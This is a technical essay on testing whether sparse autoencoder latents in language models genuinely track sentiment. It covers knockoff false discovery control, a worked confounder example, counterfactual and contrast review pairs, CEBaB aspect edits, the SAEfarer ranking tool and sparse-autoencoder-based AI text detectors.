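Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a different kind of false discovery control to sentiment. He used a dictionary of 32,768 latents for the fourth layer of the language model Pythia-70M and 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews, but kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation to make the statistics manageable.

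The method creates an artificial copy of each latent, called a knockoff. The copies imitate the correlations among the real latents, but the method generates them without using the sentiment labels. A single L1-penalised logistic regression then predicts sentiment from the latents and their copies together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight of latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight of its copy, the statistic is

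$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$$

For an uninformative latent, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. Let $N_+(t)$ be the number of latents whose statistic is $t$ or higher, and $N_-(t)$ the number whose statistic is $-t$ or lower. The method selects every latent with $W_j\ge\tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest non-zero size $t$ among the statistics that satisfies

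$$\frac{1+N_-(t)}{N_+(t)}\le q$$

At $q=0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 of the 512 latents passed, so at most 11 could have had a value of −0.158 or lower.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and 75% don't. The claim about the 75% is too strong, because failing the knockoff test isn't evidence that a latent is uninformative. The test checks whether a latent adds information beyond what the others provide, so two near-duplicates that both track sentiment could both fail.

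The guarantee also depends on how well the copies imitate the originals. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution, which can produce negative values, whereas latent activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. The guarantee applies to an average over repeated experiments, so more than 10% of these 129 latents could be false discoveries.

The study gives two further figures as evidence of a real signal. The average $W$ of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average size of $W$ among the rejected ones, but selecting the top quarter of values drawn at random from a normal distribution would give a ratio of about 2. The classifier was right on 77.4% of sentences, but it was trained on those same sentences.

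The number of latents selected, 129, matters more than either figure for deciding whether a single latent tracks sentiment. If most of these discoveries are real, information about sentiment is spread over many latents in this layer. The latent with the highest $W$ was active on 74% of the sentences, which is too many for its activity alone to distinguish positive from negative sentences in a roughly balanced collection.

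### A worked example: the same latent with and without a confounder

In this invented example, a researcher has 1,000 held-out reviews, 300 of phone chargers and 700 of novels, and a latent that seems to track negative sentiment. When the latent is active, its strength is unrelated to the rating, so the table shows only whether it is active.

| Stars | All reviews | Latent active | Share | Charger reviews | Latent active | Share |
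|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 124 | 69% | 150 | 122 | 81% |
| 2 | 100 | 48 | 48% | 60 | 46 | 77% |
| 3 | 130 | 27 | 21% | 30 | 22 | 73% |
| 4 | 230 | 29 | 13% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 5 | 360 | 34 | 9% | 30 | 20 | 67% |

Across all reviews, the share on which the latent is active falls steadily from 69% at one star to 9% at five. Count one and two stars as negative. The latent is then active on 172 of the 280 negative reviews, a recall of 61%. It is active on 262 reviews in total, so its precision is $172/262=66\%$. It also gives a false alarm on 90 of the 720 other reviews, or 12.5%. For a latent that is only on or off, the area under the curve is

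$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac12(1+\text{recall}-\text{false alarm rate})=\tfrac12(1+0.614-0.125)=0.74$$

The difference between negative and other reviews would easily pass the Bonferroni threshold, but most of it would disappear if the researcher compared reviews of chargers only with other reviews of chargers, and did the same for novels.

| | All reviews | Chargers | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reviews that are negative | 28% | 70% | 10% |
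| Precision | 66% | 73% | 13% |
| Recall | 61% | 80% | 6% |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The latent mostly tracks chargers, and these chargers happen to have low ratings. Product category is a confounder because it is related to both the latent and the rating, which creates an association between them. The small remaining difference among chargers could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06).

Precision and recall are both higher for chargers, even though the latent barely separates positive from negative reviews there. This is because 70% of charger reviews are negative, so labeling them all negative would give 70% precision and 100% recall. Precision therefore needs to be compared with the share of reviews that are negative, and recall with the false alarm rate, which is the share of positive reviews labeled negative.

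A latent for complaints about faulty devices would instead have a high AUC for chargers and an AUC of about 0.5 for novels, so it would track polarity for only one kind of product. The charger latent can't be a complaint latent, because it is active on two thirds of the five-star charger reviews.

### Confounders in real reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) found in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* that word-based classifiers of real film reviews gave "romantic" a high positive weight and "horror" a high negative one. Both words name genres, but the romantic films had better reviews than the horror films. A latent that tracks horror films could therefore be mistaken for one that tracks negative sentiment.

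Length can act in the same way. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) describes a hypothetical collection in which long texts tend to be negative. A latent whose activation rises with length, as can happen with maximum pooling, would predict low ratings there without responding to opinion. Comparing reviews of similar length within each category would reveal this, but every added condition leaves fewer reviews in each group. The method also works only for confounders the researcher has thought of and recorded.

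Testing the latent on a second collection of texts can expose other confounders. The researcher should keep the latent and its threshold fixed, since choosing them again would hide a failure. A latent that tracks genre rather than sentiment in film reviews would probably do poorly on restaurant reviews. Success on the second collection is not conclusive, because both collections may share a confounder, such as unhappy customers writing longer reviews.

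### Pairs of reviews with opposite opinions

A more direct way to remove confounders is to change the opinion in a review and leave everything else alone. Kaushik and colleagues paid online workers to do this for 2,440 film reviews. The workers had to reverse the sentiment, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Each pair therefore concerns the same film and has a broadly similar length. If $x_i^-$ and $x_i^+$ are the negative and positive versions of review $i$, and $z$ is the latent's activation, the average effect of polarity is

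$$D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z(x_i^-)-z(x_i^+)\big)$$

A latent for horror films would have about the same activation on both versions of a review, so $D$ would be near zero. The edits should include both positive reviews made negative and negative reviews made positive, because rewriting leaves traces. BERT distinguished revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. If half of the negative versions are originals and half are revisions, the responses of a latent that detects only these traces cancel out in $D$.

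Comparing accuracy on the original and revised reviews showed that some classifiers had learned something other than sentiment. A word-based classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews classified 80% of the original test reviews correctly but only 51% of the revised ones, which is about chance. BERT's accuracy fell less, from 87.4% to 82.2%.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts edit 488 of the same film reviews. BERT classified 93.8% of the originals and 84.2% of the edited versions correctly, and it got both versions right in 77.8% of pairs, a measure called consistency. These figures imply that BERT gave both versions the same label in nearly all the other pairs. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edited reviews weren't simply harder to understand.

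But these pairs don't show whether a latent tracks meaning or particular words. When the workers made a negative review positive, they often removed "bad" and "worst" and added "great" and "best", so a latent for the word "bad" would pass on many pairs. The same word-based classifier, trained on both versions, got 83.7% of the original reviews and 87.3% of the revised ones right, so vocabulary alone can separate most of them.

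Gardner and colleagues point out that such sets can show that a model fails but can't confirm that it succeeds, because nobody can write every relevant variation. A latent that fails on the pairs is therefore a poor candidate for tracking sentiment, while one that passes should still be tested on harder pairs.

### Negation, sarcasm and mixed reviews

The harder pairs should separate the opinion from its usual words. These examples are invented:

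| Pair | Expected from a negative-sentiment latent | A different result and its likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "The room was dirty." / "The room was not dirty." | Active on the first only | Active on both: it follows the word "dirty" |
| "The soup arrived cold." / "The soup arrived hot." | Active on the first only | Inactive on both: it needs explicit words of opinion |
| "Two hours in the queue. Wonderful." / "No queue at all. Wonderful." | Active on the first only | Inactive on both: it misses sarcasm |
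| "The charger is terrible." / "The novel is terrible." | About equally active on both | Active on one: it depends on the product |
| A complaint / the same complaint with neutral details added | Active on both | Inactive on the second: length or other content suppresses it |

Each type needs many pairs with different wording, because latents sometimes fail to activate on a paraphrase and a single failure could come from an unusual phrase. Pairs that change the wording but not the opinion would show how much the activation varies for reasons unrelated to polarity.

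A linear probe trained on sarcastic and sincere reviews can help determine whether a failure on sarcasm comes from the latent or the embedding model. If the probe separates new pairs that the latent misses, the embedding contains the information but the latent doesn't capture it. If the probe fails too, the embedding model may not have encoded the sarcasm. Kaushik and colleagues' collection already contains some suitable pairs, because their workers sometimes made praise sarcastic by putting words such as "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks.

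For mixed reviews, the best existing resource comes from Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and had online workers change the opinion on food, service, ambiance or noise, or remove it. The result was 15,089 texts, each rated by five people for every aspect and for the meal as a whole. The different edits can tell apart three kinds of latent that would all be active on a review praising the lobster and criticising a rude waiter:

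| What the latent tracks | The waiter becomes friendly | The review no longer mentions the waiter | The lobster becomes terrible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service as a topic | no change | falls | no change |
| Complaints about service | falls | falls | no change |
| Overall negative sentiment | falls | falls | rises |

The ratings provide another check. In a similar example of theirs, changing the review to call the lobster terrible lowers the overall rating from 4 to 2, while calling the decor lousy lowers it only to 3. A latent for overall sentiment should respond more to the first edit.

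If no edited version of a review exists, a researcher can compare the review with a different one that has the desired opinions on all four aspects. Abraham and colleagues used this comparison as a baseline, and most of the explanation methods they tested did not outperform it. The comparison controls for the four aspects but not for the restaurant, the writer or the length.

These three studies tested classifiers and explanation methods, not sparse latents. Researchers have started to build paired tests for dictionaries, but for concepts other than sentiment. *CE-Bench* (2025) contains 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories about 1,000 subjects, all written by GPT-4.1. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues match latents to concepts that people have marked in images, then check the matches with pairs of images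 that differ in one attribute.

### Ranking latents by class and by error

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* presents SAEfarer, a tool that helps users find latents related to a classifier's predictions and mistakes. The example classifier sorts news articles into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. Its dictionary has 6,144 latents, of which eight are active on each token. An article counts as activating a latent if at least one of its tokens does.

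For each latent, the tool counts the articles that activate it, grouped by true and predicted class. The user chooses a group, such as science articles misclassified as business, and the tool ranks latents by the share of their articles in that group. With a sentiment classifier, ranking by true class would find latents that are active mainly on negative reviews. Ranking by negative reviews misclassified as positive might find latents for sarcasm or polite complaints.

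The first of these rankings is precision, so it has the weakness seen in the worked example. The charger latent would score 66% and could appear near the top. A latent active on only three reviews, all negative, would score 100%. However, the tool shows how often each latent is active and lets users filter the list. The rankings also ignore how strongly a latent activates.

Five doctoral students tried the tool for 30 minutes each and generally found the rankings helpful. Some found latents with high error rates where the classifier's errors seemed reasonable. Because the tool showed only short excerpts, they couldn't tell whether the classifier or the official label was wrong. The same doubt arises when star ratings serve as sentiment labels.

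A latent's high rank also doesn't show how changing it would affect the model's output. In an example that Guo and colleagues picked after seeing their results, Gemma 2 9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Switching off the latent that an association-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

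### Lessons from auditable text detectors

The most thorough recent work using latents as classifiers is on detecting AI-written text rather than sentiment. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) take each latent's maximum activation over a text's tokens and discard latents whose labels predict their activations poorly. A logistic regression on the remaining latents then classifies the text, and an auditor can read the labels of the latents that contributed most to the decision.

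On a test set of texts from new sources, the best version of these detectors that used only well-labelled latents had an AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.856 for a Gemma 2 2B model fine-tuned for the same task. On texts from familiar sources, the fine-tuned model was slightly better (0.998 against 0.969). But the comparison doesn't include an ordinary linear probe on the original Gemma model's vectors, so the detectors' advantage on new sources could come from those vectors rather than from the latents.

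Dugan and colleagues also tested individual labels by giving a language model one latent's label and having it rewrite a text to remove only the property the label described. They then compared the change in the detector's output with the latent's estimated importance. The correlation was between 0.69 and 0.81 for academic peer reviews and between 0.36 and 0.62 for a more varied collection.

A similar test could rewrite a hotel review to remove its negativity and check whether the complaint latent stops activating. It would have to measure other latents too, because rewriting can also change them. In one of Dugan and colleagues' settings, the targeted latents changed by 0.25 on a normalised scale, while the others changed by 0.22.

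The readable labels exposed some obvious shortcuts. One latent responds to double colons after bold headings, which occurred in 11 human peer reviews and more than 54,000 by GPT-4o. It is debatable whether a detector should use this clue, since it may be a real pattern in GPT-4o's writing. Sentiment is a clearer case, because a latent for exclamation marks may predict five stars but doesn't track a favourable opinion.

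A label can also be too broad in a way that no test on the same collection would reveal. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the collection follows "Hello", the label "the word Tom" gets a perfect score. They informally checked some of their latents and found that about half had labels that were too broad to some degree. A latent labelled "negative review" in a collection of hotel reviews could similarly be active only on complaints that mention a room.
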